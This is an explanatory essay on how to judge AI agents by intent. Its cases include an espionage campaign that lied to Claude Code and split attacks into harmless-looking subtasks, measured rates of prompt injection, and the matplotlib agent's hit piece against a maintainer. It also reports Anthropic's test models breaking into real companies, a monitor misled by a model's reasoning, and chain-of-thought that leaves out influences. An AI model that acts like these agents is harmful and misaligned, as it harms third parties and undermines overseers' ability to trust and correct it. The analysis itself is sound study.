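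The real load on the council's server might be lower, because Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI often answer one user's question from a copy of the page fetched for another. The copy can be out of date by half an hour to a day or more, so some residents could get an old flood warning.

A site owner can limit the total number of requests from a fetcher that gives its name. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers give theirs, so a site can count all the requests from each, whichever users are behind them. xAI's fetcher sent the user-agent strings of ordinary browsers, from addresses spread over more than a thousand networks. Its requests would look to the council like those of many unrelated people.

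Shopping agents can also cause harm together. If a shop has 40 pairs of boots on sale and 40 customers' agents each put a pair in the basket while they compare prices elsewhere, nobody else can buy the boots for a while. OWASP lists tying up stock in this way as a threat, and the shop would suffer the same effect here even though every agent was working for a genuine customer.

This kind of harm could grow quickly even if no agent behaves worse. According to figures from the security company HUMAN Security, cited by Fortune (2026), traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew almost eightyfold (7,851%) in a year. Growth that fast usually starts from a very small base, and crawlers that collect training data still accounted for 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

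In the flood example, the assistants' developers, unlike the residents, could have known how many requests the residents' questions would cause, because the developers decided how many requests the assistants sent and whether they waited when a server signalled that they should. Asking the developers to change those settings would help the council more than trying to work out which of 10,000 worried people meant harm.

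## Whose intent counts when an agent does harm?

A price scraper's only purpose is the one its operator gave it, so a site owner trying to work out its purpose has only one person's intent to consider. An AI agent involves more people. Its developer may have trained it to refuse what its user asks for, and its operator may never know about the task. A third party can plant instructions in a page the agent reads. The agent also chooses its own steps, so it can do harm that none of these people wanted.

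Anyone who judges an agent by intent therefore has to decide whose intent to judge. In several well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026, the judgment depends heavily on that choice.

### Spies who claimed to be testers

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

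Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the spies claimed to work for legitimate security firms and presented the job as defensive testing. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude then did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and using it to get in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. Claude often exaggerated what it had found, and sometimes reported stolen passwords that didn't work.

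The spies were both operator and user. They meant to steal information, but they hid this by describing an honest security test in their instructions to the agent. Anthropic, the developer, had tried to prevent this use. Anyone who judged the campaign by the agent's instructions or the developer's intentions would have called it harmless, so judging it correctly depends on knowing the spies' own purpose.

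The spies relied mostly on open-source tools that professional testers also use, so a target could have mistaken the early scans for a test. But a target, unlike Claude, could check whether it had hired anyone to test its systems. Its security staff could have disproved the cover story by looking through their contracts, which would have shown that the visitor had no permission, whatever its motives.

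The scale of the activity eventually exposed the campaign. At its peak, Claude was carrying out several operations a second, and Anthropic says the sustained activity triggered detection. By then, the cover story had lasted long enough for the spies to launch their campaign. Anthropic could see the work against many targets because it all passed through its service, whereas each target could see only its own share. Others have since made similar attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations, from cyberattacks to surveillance and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

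### Tasks divided into harmless parts

The spies also used software that split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. According to Anthropic, each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked the whole attack and combined the results, so no copy of Claude needed to see the full plan.

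Someone can divide an ordinary research task in the same way. A stalker whose agent refused to research a woman could ask one agent about her profession, another about local running clubs and a third about the background of a photograph, then combine the answers himself. Each agent would get a question that many people might ask.

Someone who splits a harmful task into separate requests knows what he intends, but no single request reveals it. A developer who judges the requests one at a time has no reason to refuse any of them. Splitting up a task isn't suspicious in itself either, because agents often divide long jobs among several copies to save time.

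A developer can look for patterns across an account's requests, and Anthropic says it is working on ways to investigate large, distributed attacks. But a careful user can spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models. To connect requests, the developer also has to keep and compare users' request histories, which many innocent users would dislike.

Even the complete plan may not show whether the intent was malicious, since a legitimate security test can look much the same. Someone who pieced together the whole espionage campaign would still have needed to ask whether the targets had agreed to it.

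### A customer's agent that follows somebody else

Prompt injection can make an agent do harm even when its user has done nothing wrong. In the earlier example, hidden text in a product review led the boots customer's agent to buy a gift card and send the code to a stranger. The customer wanted boots, and the agent's operator wanted to serve her. The only malicious person was whoever wrote the review, who never sent the shop a suspicious request.

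The shop would see a known customer's account, perhaps a valid signature, and an order for a gift card. It might notice that the agent had spent four minutes comparing boots before buying the card, but a customer who remembered a birthday could do the same. The order would look fine whether the shop judged it by the customer's intent, by disclosure or by behaviour.

If the hidden text is in a review on the shop's own site, the shop has the evidence and can search its pages for such instructions. It can't do this if the agent picked up the text earlier from a hiking blog.

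Recent studies seem to disagree about how easily this happens. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, Saban (2026) tried 140 hand-written, multi-step attacks on two recent models as they used a browser, and none succeeded. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.6%. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports average success rates above 90% for attacks that work through what the page displays and that the attacker adjusts to the agent.

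How often an injection succeeds seems to depend largely on whether the attacker can revise its text. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks. The original injections succeeded on between 0.5% and 4% of tasks. When the researchers could make up to 64 attempts on each task, revising the text as they went, success rose to 31% against Anthropic's Sonnet 5, 65% against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% against the other five.

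Those higher figures count a task as a success for the attacker if any of the attempts worked, so they don't measure the risk of a single visit. An attack with a 2% chance of working on each independent try has about a 73% chance of working at least once in 64 tries. A real attacker may also not know what the agent's user has asked for, or whether an attempt has worked. But someone who controls a popular page may get thousands of visits to practise on.

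Saban attributes the high rates in earlier studies mainly to computer-optimised attack text, which fits the *BrowseSafe++* results. Saban also found that the two models' resistance didn't carry over to their work as coding agents, where hand-written attacks succeeded up to 100% of the time. A model's good record in the browser is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle instructions hidden elsewhere.

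*BrowseSafe++* also distinguished attacks that only affect the agent's answer from attacks that make it change something, such as data in an account. Against Sonnet 5, attacks on the answer succeeded 41% of the time and attacks that required a change succeeded 8% of the time. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81% and 29%. The lower rates for changes are good news for a shop worried about false orders, but an altered answer can hurt the customer without leaving any sign on the shop's server. A compromised agent might tell her that a leaky pair of boots is the best available, and if she approves the purchase, the shop receives an ordinary order.

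If the shop discovers that an agent has bought a gift card for a thief, blocking the customer's account would prevent another loss but treat the victim as the culprit. The shop would do better to cancel the order and leave her account open while she deals with the agent, which it can do without deciding whose intent counts.

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

The harm in the matplotlib incident may not have come from a malicious person. Matplotlib is a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a request to make a small speed improvement to it. Scott Shambaugh, one of the library's volunteer maintainers, closed the request. The project required every new contribution to involve a person who understood the change, and it had reserved this task for beginners to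 learn from.

The agent responded by researching Shambaugh and publishing a blog post of about 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh wrote that the agent had tried to bully its way into the software by attacking his reputation. The agent later posted an apology but kept offering code to other projects.

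Nobody at matplotlib knew who was running the account. It did little to hide that it was an agent, and Willison (2026) noted the crab and lobster emoji in its profile, which suggested OpenClaw, the free AI agent program. The account met only half of the disclosure criterion because it didn't name the person it was acting for.

The operator later came forward anonymously and, in a statement that Shambaugh published, described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could find and fix bugs in scientific software. The agent also had instructions to blog about its work. The operator's replies to it were usually five to ten words long, and when it reported someone's comment, the operator typically answered, "you respond, dont ask me".

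The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say", but the sentences on either side are denials, so a "not" is probably missing. Shambaugh also treats the statement as a denial. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six days after the post.

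The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions, not to stand down if it was right, and not to be an "asshole". Nothing in the file mentioned attacking people who rejected the agent's code. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the line about not standing down had first appeared. Even the agent's written instructions are therefore uncertain evidence of what its operator wanted.

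Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while pretending to be an AI. The main evidence that the agent acted alone is its activity. Shambaugh found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them. But the operator is anonymous, waited days to come forward and may have made up the file. No complete log of the operator's messages is available, and a person could have given one short order during those 59 hours.

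If the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely is right, judging the agent by its operator's intent gives an odd result. The operator had a good purpose, improving scientific software, which matplotlib's maintainers shared. No one would have intended the attack, unless the agent itself can have intentions. Shambaugh also considers it possible that the operator wrote a combative personality file and then failed to monitor the agent. That would be careless but not malicious, and neither "good bot" nor "bad bot" describes a careless operator very well.

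Shambaugh argues that it matters little whether an operator wanted the attack or left an agent to rewrite its own goals, because the damage is the same. That is right for the person under attack and for a platform deciding whether to remove the post. The difference matters more for preventing the next attack. Banning a malicious operator may stop that operator, but if fairly ordinary instructions produced the post, agents run by people who mean no harm could do the same.

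Matplotlib's rule classified the agent correctly without reference to intent. Shambaugh closed the contribution because it didn't have a suitable person behind it. But the rule protected only the code. Because the maintainers had enforced it, the agent published an attack on its own blog, where they had no control. Its behaviour on the project's page had given them little warning. By the time anyone could judge the post, people were already reading it, and about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

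The operator had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The statement doesn't show that the operator did this to avoid detection, but the switching had some of the same effect as the spies' division of tasks.

### Tests that reached real companies

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that the company's models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January. In every test, the model's task was to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions didn't specify which systems the model could attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

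The models got into real systems in different ways:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account.
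- An internal research model lost its target when the test machine shut down, searched nearby addresses and broke into an unrelated company's system. It stopped after recognising the company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and it then broke into another party's machine.

Anthropic wanted to measure what its models could do so that it could release them safely, and Irregular, the company that built the tests, wanted to help. Neither meant to harm anyone, but the task was an attack, and it hit real companies. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. If they had, the intrusions would have looked the same to them as a criminal's. Anthropic could authorise an attack on a fictional company but not on theirs, so its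 good purpose was irrelevant to whether the models should have been in their systems.

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, on the grounds that Claude had believed its targets were part of a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on Claude's own account of its beliefs.

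One reason for the change was an experiment with Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence at only about 1% of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards continuing and that its conduct had been reckless. In July, Anthropic had attributed the same intrusions to a false belief.

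Opus 4.7 differed because its written reasoning correctly described the target as a real company, but it assumed that the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record and changed what it read. Without changes, it acted against the company in about 69% of reruns. A registration record showing that the business had existed for years made almost no difference, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access wasn't permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read data. A stronger warning in the user's instructions reduced it to zero.

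So in these reruns, which involved only one model in one unusual situation, a plain statement about permission affected the model, but proof that its target was real didn't. A site owner can post such a statement without knowing a visitor's purpose. Its effect may weaken as the model takes more steps, however. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it which systems were in scope immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own steps came in between.

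Asking the agent whether it has permission is less reliable. Opus 4.7 answered that it had authorisation in 75% of Anthropic's trials. When the researchers then asked who had granted it, the model said every time that nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of how agents fail, also found that agents repeatedly misrepresented people's intent, authority and ownership. A site could get a confident answer from an agent that had misunderstood its instructions.

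Information about an agent's apparent purpose can make a judgement worse. Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor could read the model's reasoning, which described the targets as simulated, and treated the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

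According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in separate tests where the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a hidden connection can't explain every incident of this kind. Willison found this "entirely unsurprising", since the institute had also switched off the safeguards meant to prevent cyberattacks. Testers with an excellent reason for running a test can still give too little thought to who else it might affect.

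Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything. In a simulated version of the tests, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The scenarios were designed to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates don't show how often an agent would take such actions in real use.

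### The cases against the three criteria

Judging an agent by intent can fail in three ways. The verdict is wrong if it rests on the purpose of someone who didn't want the harm, or on a purpose someone made up. There is no clear verdict if the purpose behind the harm doesn't belong to any identifiable person, or doesn't apply to the act being judged. The verdict comes too late if evidence of intent appears only after the damage. The table includes the password guesser for comparison because its operator's purpose is the only one involved.

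| Case | Intent | Disclosure | Behaviour | Verdict based on intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guesser | The operator means to break into accounts | Usually disguised | Repeated failed logins | Right, and easy to infer from the act |
| Espionage campaign | The spies mean to steal, but their instructions describe defensive testing | The spies lie to the agent about who they are | Resembles a hired test until the intrusion | Wrong if based on the instructions; too late if it waits for the spies' real aim |
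| Divided tasks | The planner means harm, but no single request shows it | Each request can be truthful | Each part looks ordinary | Undefined for each part; too late once the parts come together |
| Hijacked shopping agent | The user means well; an outsider means to steal | Can be complete and accurate | An ordinary order | Wrong if based on the user; too late if the outsider's part emerges after the order |
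| Matplotlib incident | The operator probably wanted to fix software | Openly an agent, but for an unknown person | Ordinary code request, then a public attack | Undefined if nobody directed the attack; too late if somebody did |
| Anthropic's tests | The testers mean to measure a model's abilities | The victims know nothing of the test | Real intrusions | Wrong: a good purpose, but no permission from the victims |

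## Can an AI agent have intentions, and can anyone read them?

If nobody ordered the attack on matplotlib's maintainer, only the agent could have intended it. Some lawyers and computer scientists think software can't intend anything because it has no mind. Others define intention by how an agent would have acted in different circumstances, a test that software could pass without being conscious. Even if they are right, a site owner would still need a way to find out what a visiting agent intends.

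### Software without a mind

An actor memorises a script intentionally, but a language model can reproduce a passage from its training data word for word even though nothing in its training singled that passage out. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, use this example to warn lawyers about words such as "memorize", which computer scientists apply to models as technical terms. They write that the models "lack intent or feeling". On this view, "the agent wanted the tickets" is also just a convenient way to describe what a program did.

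This creates a difficulty for legal rules that depend on what somebody meant to do. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) summarises Yavar Bathaee's account of the problem, from his article on the failure of intent tests. One of Bathaee's examples is spoofing, which means placing orders on a financial market while intending to cancel them, in order to mislead other traders. An order cancelled after an honest change of mind looks the same. If a program worked out the strategy for itself, and programs can't intend anything, a prosecutor may be unable to show that there was an offence.

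In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue that AI agents, "at least the ones we currently have", don't have intentions in the way people do. A rule that depends on intention might therefore let people escape liability by using an agent. Ayres and Balkin would instead apply objective standards, which judge conduct against an outside measure, such as what a reasonable person would have done, regardless of the actor's intent. In a shorter version for Oxford's law faculty, they add that the programs aren't the responsible actors, which leaves responsibility with the people who build and use them.

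An objective standard works well for the matplotlib incident. We can ask whether a reasonable operator would have told an agent not to stand down and then let it publish posts that nobody had read first. We can answer that even if neither the operator nor the agent intended the attack.

Deciding what counts as reasonable is harder. Ashton asks whether a court should compare an algorithm with a reasonable person or with a reasonable algorithm, which might be much better than a person at some things and lack common sense about others. An agent might also be reasonable to use once but unreasonable to use on many tasks. If it has a 0.1% chance of doing serious damage on each task, an operator who runs it on 1,000 independent tasks has about a 63% chance of causing serious damage at least once.

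Objective standards can also put a spy and a careless tester in the same position, since both fell short of reasonable conduct. Ayres and Balkin answer this well by setting aside only the software's intentions, so a court could still punish the spy more severely for the spy's own intentions.

### What would the agent have done otherwise?

Intention may not require a human mind. Ashton points to New Caledonian crows, which bend wire into hooks to reach food, and to companies, which can commit crimes. The company example is weaker, because a company's intent arguably comes from the people in it. But it is hard to describe the crow's behaviour without saying that the crow bends the wire to get the food.

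Computer scientists have tried to define that "in order to" precisely. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the test that an agent intends an outcome if it wouldn't have acted had the action made no difference to that outcome. In the paper's example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is having lunch with Sibella. Louis wouldn't have planted the bomb if it couldn't affect Rufus, but he would have planted it even if it couldn't affect Sibella. By this test, he intends to kill Rufus but not Sibella.

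The simple test fails if Louis wants both of them dead and either death alone would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would still plant it to kill Sibella if Rufus were safe, or to kill Rufus if Sibella were safe, so by this test he intends neither death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by testing sets of outcomes together.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, build on that work. In their definition, an agent that takes action *a* intentionally causes an outcome in a particular situation if three conditions hold:

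1. The outcome belongs to a set of outcomes *Y* (perhaps with no other members), and the situation belongs to a set of situations *W* in which *a* brings about *Y*.
2. The agent had an alternative, *a*′, that would have been at least as good for it if something had guaranteed *Y* in *W* anyway.
3. No smaller version of *Y* or *W* would satisfy the second condition.

The second condition is U(*a*) ≤ U(*a*′ with *Y* fixed), where U is the value the agent expects given its beliefs, and "fixed" means that *Y* is set in *W* to whatever *a* would have produced. The third condition excludes anything that wasn't part of the agent's reason for acting. Someone who donates to charity to help people, impress friends and save tax intends all three, but doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter.

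Another example shows how the definition distinguishes an intended result from a side effect. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get it anyway. Destroying the car is a side effect, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. The definition also counts the steps towards a goal as intended. A robot that has to get beans to make coffee intends to get them, because it would skip that step if it already had them.

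### Four tickets and twenty accounts

Suppose a user tells an agent to get four tickets for a popular concert. The site holds a draw that allows one entry per account, and each entry has a 10% chance of winning the right to buy four tickets. The agent opens twenty accounts and enters with all of them, which raises its chance of at least one win to about 88%.

To apply the definition, we have to assume something about the agent's goal. Suppose the tickets are worth 1 to it and each account takes time and effort worth 0.01. Twenty accounts are then worth 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68, and one account is worth 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09.

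Would the agent have opened twenty accounts if the extra ones hadn't helped? Its chance of winning would have stayed at 10%, so twenty accounts would have been worth 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. One account would have been better, so the answer is no. The fuller definition compares opening twenty accounts with opening one while fixing different outcomes in advance:

| What is fixed in advance | Value of opening one account | At least 0.68? | Result |
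|---|---|---|---|
| The user gets the tickets as often as with twenty accounts | 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87 | Yes | Intended as the goal |
| The user has twenty entries in the draw | 0.88 − 0.01 = 0.87 | Yes | Intended as a means |
| Other buyers lose as many tickets as they would to twenty accounts | 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 | No | Side effect |

So the agent intends to get the tickets and to have twenty entries, but not to deprive anybody else. Its goal would be met equally well if the band added another night and everyone got in. The set of situations *W* also matters. If the first account would have won anyway, the other nineteen didn't cause the win, so the agent didn't intentionally cause it by opening them.

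The result for other buyers depends on how we describe their loss. In the table, their loss could happen without helping the agent, for example because the organiser gave the tickets to a sponsor. Suppose we instead fix the outcome that no other buyer takes these four tickets and they stay on sale until the user's agent buys them. The agent would then need only one account, so by the same test it would have intended the other buyers to lose out. At a sold-out concert, "my user gets these seats" and "nobody else gets these seats" are almost the same event, and the mathematics doesn't determine which description to use.

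The intention we find also depends on which alternative we compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who could save two people but ruin his new shoes, or save one person and keep the shoes clean. He saves one. If we compare this only with doing nothing, then under the definition he intended to save a life. To find that he also intended to protect his shoes, we have to compare it with saving two people, which is what he ought to have done. Similarly, to find out why the agent opened twenty accounts, we have to compare that with opening one, as the site's rule allows. The definition looks purely factual, but it relies on somebody's view of the proper alternative.

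### Harm that the agent foresees

Many people would say the agent wronged the other buyers whether or not it meant to. English law has a category, oblique intent, for results that somebody foresees but doesn't aim at. Ashton's standard example is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on it. He doesn't want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will almost certainly die if the bomb goes off.

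Ashton's definition depends on whether the side effect is almost certain if the plan succeeds, so the bomb's unreliability doesn't matter. The ticket agent's plan also has about a 12% chance of failing. But if it succeeds and the concert sells out, other buyers will almost certainly get four fewer tickets. If the agent can predict this, it obliquely intends their loss, whereas under Ward and colleagues' definition it doesn't intend the loss.

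Ashton's definition of direct intent, the more serious kind, might also cover the loss. Under it, a foreseeable result counts as an aim if the agent had an alternative less likely to cause it. Opening one account was less likely to deprive other buyers, so on a literal reading the agent directly intended to deprive them. Ashton considers whether this clause is too strong and defends it as reflecting how courts infer aims from evidence. It seems too strong here, since the agent gains nothing from other buyers missing out.

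Oblique intent has the opposite problem, because it covers too many people. A fan who enters the draw once and wins also knows that somebody else will miss out. The fan and the agent have the same attitude to the other buyers. The difference is that the agent entered twenty times in a draw that allowed one entry per person.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a way to compare them that doesn't depend on intention. Their degree of blameworthiness starts with how much more likely the action made a bad outcome than an alternative would have, and reduces this if the alternative was costly:

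blame = (P(harm after *a*) − P(harm after *a*′)) × (*N* − extra cost of *a*′) / *N*

*N* sets how much an alternative's extra cost reduces the blame. A negative difference in probability or a negative extra cost counts as zero. Opening twenty accounts instead of one raises the chance of taking four tickets from other buyers from 10% to 88%. Opening one would have cost less, so the degree of blame relative to entering once is the full difference, 0.78. By the same comparison, the fan who enters once has a degree of zero.

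An agent can be judged by probabilities other than its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a doctor who prescribes a harmful drug without reading its warning. They would judge the doctor by the probabilities that someone who had read the warning would have assigned, which is close to Ayres and Balkin's objective standards.

The formula works less well for groups. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of overfishing, each fisherman may reasonably believe that the others will take too much anyway, so each has little individual blame even though together they destroy the stock. Similarly, if thousands of agents each opened twenty accounts, each agent's extra entries would barely change an ordinary fan's chances. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest treating the group as a single agent, but don't settle how to divide the blame among its members.

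### Scoring how intentional an agent is

These definitions assume that we already know what the agent values. A proposal from 2026 tries to avoid this by scoring behaviour instead. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, define the Functional Intentionality Test, in which evaluators give a system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or whether its behaviour serves a stable objective
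- foresight, or whether it anticipates consequences
- volition, or whether it starts actions that nobody asked for
- temporal commitment, or whether it keeps to a plan over time and after interruptions
- coherence, or whether its steps and explanations fit together

The score is the average of the five. An average below 1 puts the system at level 0, and levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 begin at 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.6. The test would use planning exercises, jobs that require several tools, and deliberate interruptions. Chiappetta and Mahari estimate that a hypothetical assistant drafting and revising contracts with little supervision would score about 3, enough for level 3. They would then either require a lawyer to approve important clauses or limit what the assistant could change by itself.

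Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that nobody has validated the test. Human evaluators may disagree about the scores, the boundaries between levels are provisional, and a system might behave differently during the test than in use. Averaging also hides important differences. An agent with full marks on everything except foresight, where it scores 0, would average 3.2 and reach level 3, the same level as a much more cautious agent that scored around 3 on every dimension. They recommend looking at the separate scores when choosing safeguards, which is better than relying on the level.

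The bigger limitation for a website is that the test measures how far an agent behaves as if it had intentions, but not what those intentions are. The ticket agent would get the same score whether it worked for a family or a tout. A high score might be a reason to supervise an agent more closely, but it wouldn't help the site decide which user's order to accept.

### Tracing intent back to people

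In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) use an AI agent's behaviour as evidence about the people responsible for it. In their main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot creates several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user asked only for a report, and the developer can say it sells a general-purpose tool.

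Mukherjee and Chang would have a court examine three features of the system after the harm. The court would treat the system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict outcomes as a proxy for foresight, and its safety design as a proxy for the care its makers took. It would then draw a graph of the people and programs involved to trace how each person's choices contributed to the harm.

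The evidence could distinguish between degrees of fault. Training the ticket agent with rewards for getting round purchase limits would be strong evidence that the developer meant it to do so. A reward for obtaining tickets at any cost would suggest recklessness or negligence. For safety design, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from an American negligence case, which requires a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. If asking the user before opening a second account cost 10p per order and prevented a 1% chance of £50 in losses to others, the expected loss would be 50p, so a careful developer would add the question.

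The method suits a program with one fixed objective better than a general-purpose agent. The request for concert tickets came from the user, and the developer's reward function need not mention tickets. Mukherjee and Chang also suggest that developers should answer for risks described in their training data. A model trained on much of the web has processed descriptions of almost every known kind of harm, so their suggestion, taken literally, would make nearly any harm foreseeable. They leave courts to set the limits. A claimant would still have to prove causation and damages, which the method doesn't cover.

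A related approach would let the law treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a legal person. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes factors for deciding when to do this, and cites experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Ayres and Balkin could accept the experiments and still say that the behavior of the people involved is what matters. The disagreement is mainly about whether calling an agent's conduct "intentional" helps a court.

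### Evidence about an agent's reasons

An investigator who wants to know why the agent opened twenty accounts could begin with its instructions. "Get me four tickets, whatever it takes" would suggest that the user accepted at least some rule-breaking, while "get me four tickets" would not show whether they did. Users can also give dishonest instructions, as they did in the espionage campaign.

Logs show what the agent did and in what order. If it opened accounts one at a time after each losing entry and stopped when one won, it was probably opening them to get the tickets. But the log would look much the same if the agent had copied the method from a fan forum without thinking about the other buyers, and so hadn't foreseen that they would lose out.

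Ashton hopes that software will be easier to examine than people. In an English murder case, the trial judge told the jury that they couldn't take the top off a man's head to see what he had intended. An investigator can inspect an algorithm, however, and in some programs can read the probability assigned to each result. A language model has no comparable list of beliefs and aims. The closest thing is its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act.

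That reasoning often leaves out what influenced the model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 models that anyone can download. Young gave them 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a remark that the user favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Young checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time.

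Earlier tests produced lower figures. Young cites rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, both released in early 2025. In the same work, models that had learned in training to exploit hints for a reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. That result is worrying if a developer rewards a ticket agent for getting tickets. The review of past research in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives a figure of under 20% for models trained by trial and error to reason.

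The percentages depend partly on how the cases are classified. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The tests also used exam questions, which give a model much less to write about than an agent has when it spends ten minutes opening accounts.

A long task may make the reasoning more informative. According to the research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, but a model may also keep reasoning for show long after it has settled on an answer. The ticket agent probably needs to write down which email address belongs to which account, but it can disregard the rule of one entry per person without writing anything. Its reasoning may therefore be a better guide to how it opened the accounts than to why it thought this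 was acceptable.

An investigator could also rerun the agent with one thing changed, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7. Ward and colleagues had tried this informally with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They told it that a user thought he was having a heart attack and was asking whether to chew aspirin, and it told him to call for emergency help. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By their definition, this was evidence that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him medical help. An investigator could similarly tell the ticket agent that the user already had four tickets and see whether it still opened the accounts.

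Ward and colleagues demonstrated a weakness in their own method. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when the user didn't say what the instructions were for, but refused when he added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he already knew. A more likely explanation is that the word "C-4" led GPT-4 to detect what it was translating, so the researchers had changed more than the one fact about the user that they meant to change.

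The rerun can also lead to the opposite error. If opening accounts takes the agent almost no effort, it might open all twenty even with the tickets already secured, and we would wrongly conclude that it hadn't opened them to get the tickets. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour reveals intention only for an agent that reliably makes the best choice in every variation and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how well language models fit that description. Their behavioural test is also very broad, since any system that adapts to changes can count as having intentions, perhaps even a thermostat that switches off when the sun warms the room.

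*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a numerical "intention quotient" for cases where an autonomous system has caused harm, and a separate measure of how much agency the system had. An investigator would compare what the system did with what it would have done in similar situations. This comparison requires a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, which is easier to build for a car approaching a pedestrian than for an agent on the open web.

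### What the ticket site can see

The ticket site usually has none of this evidence when it has to decide whether to accept the entries. The user has the instructions, the operator has the logs, and the developer may not publish the model's reasoning. The site can't rerun someone else's agent, and the draw may close before anyone could study the results. It can see only twenty new accounts, perhaps with similar names or the same payment card.

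It could ask the agent what it is doing, but the agent would reply in its public answer, where models seem less forthcoming than in their private reasoning. Using a simple keyword search, Young found that models acknowledged the hints in their reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in their answers in 28.6%.

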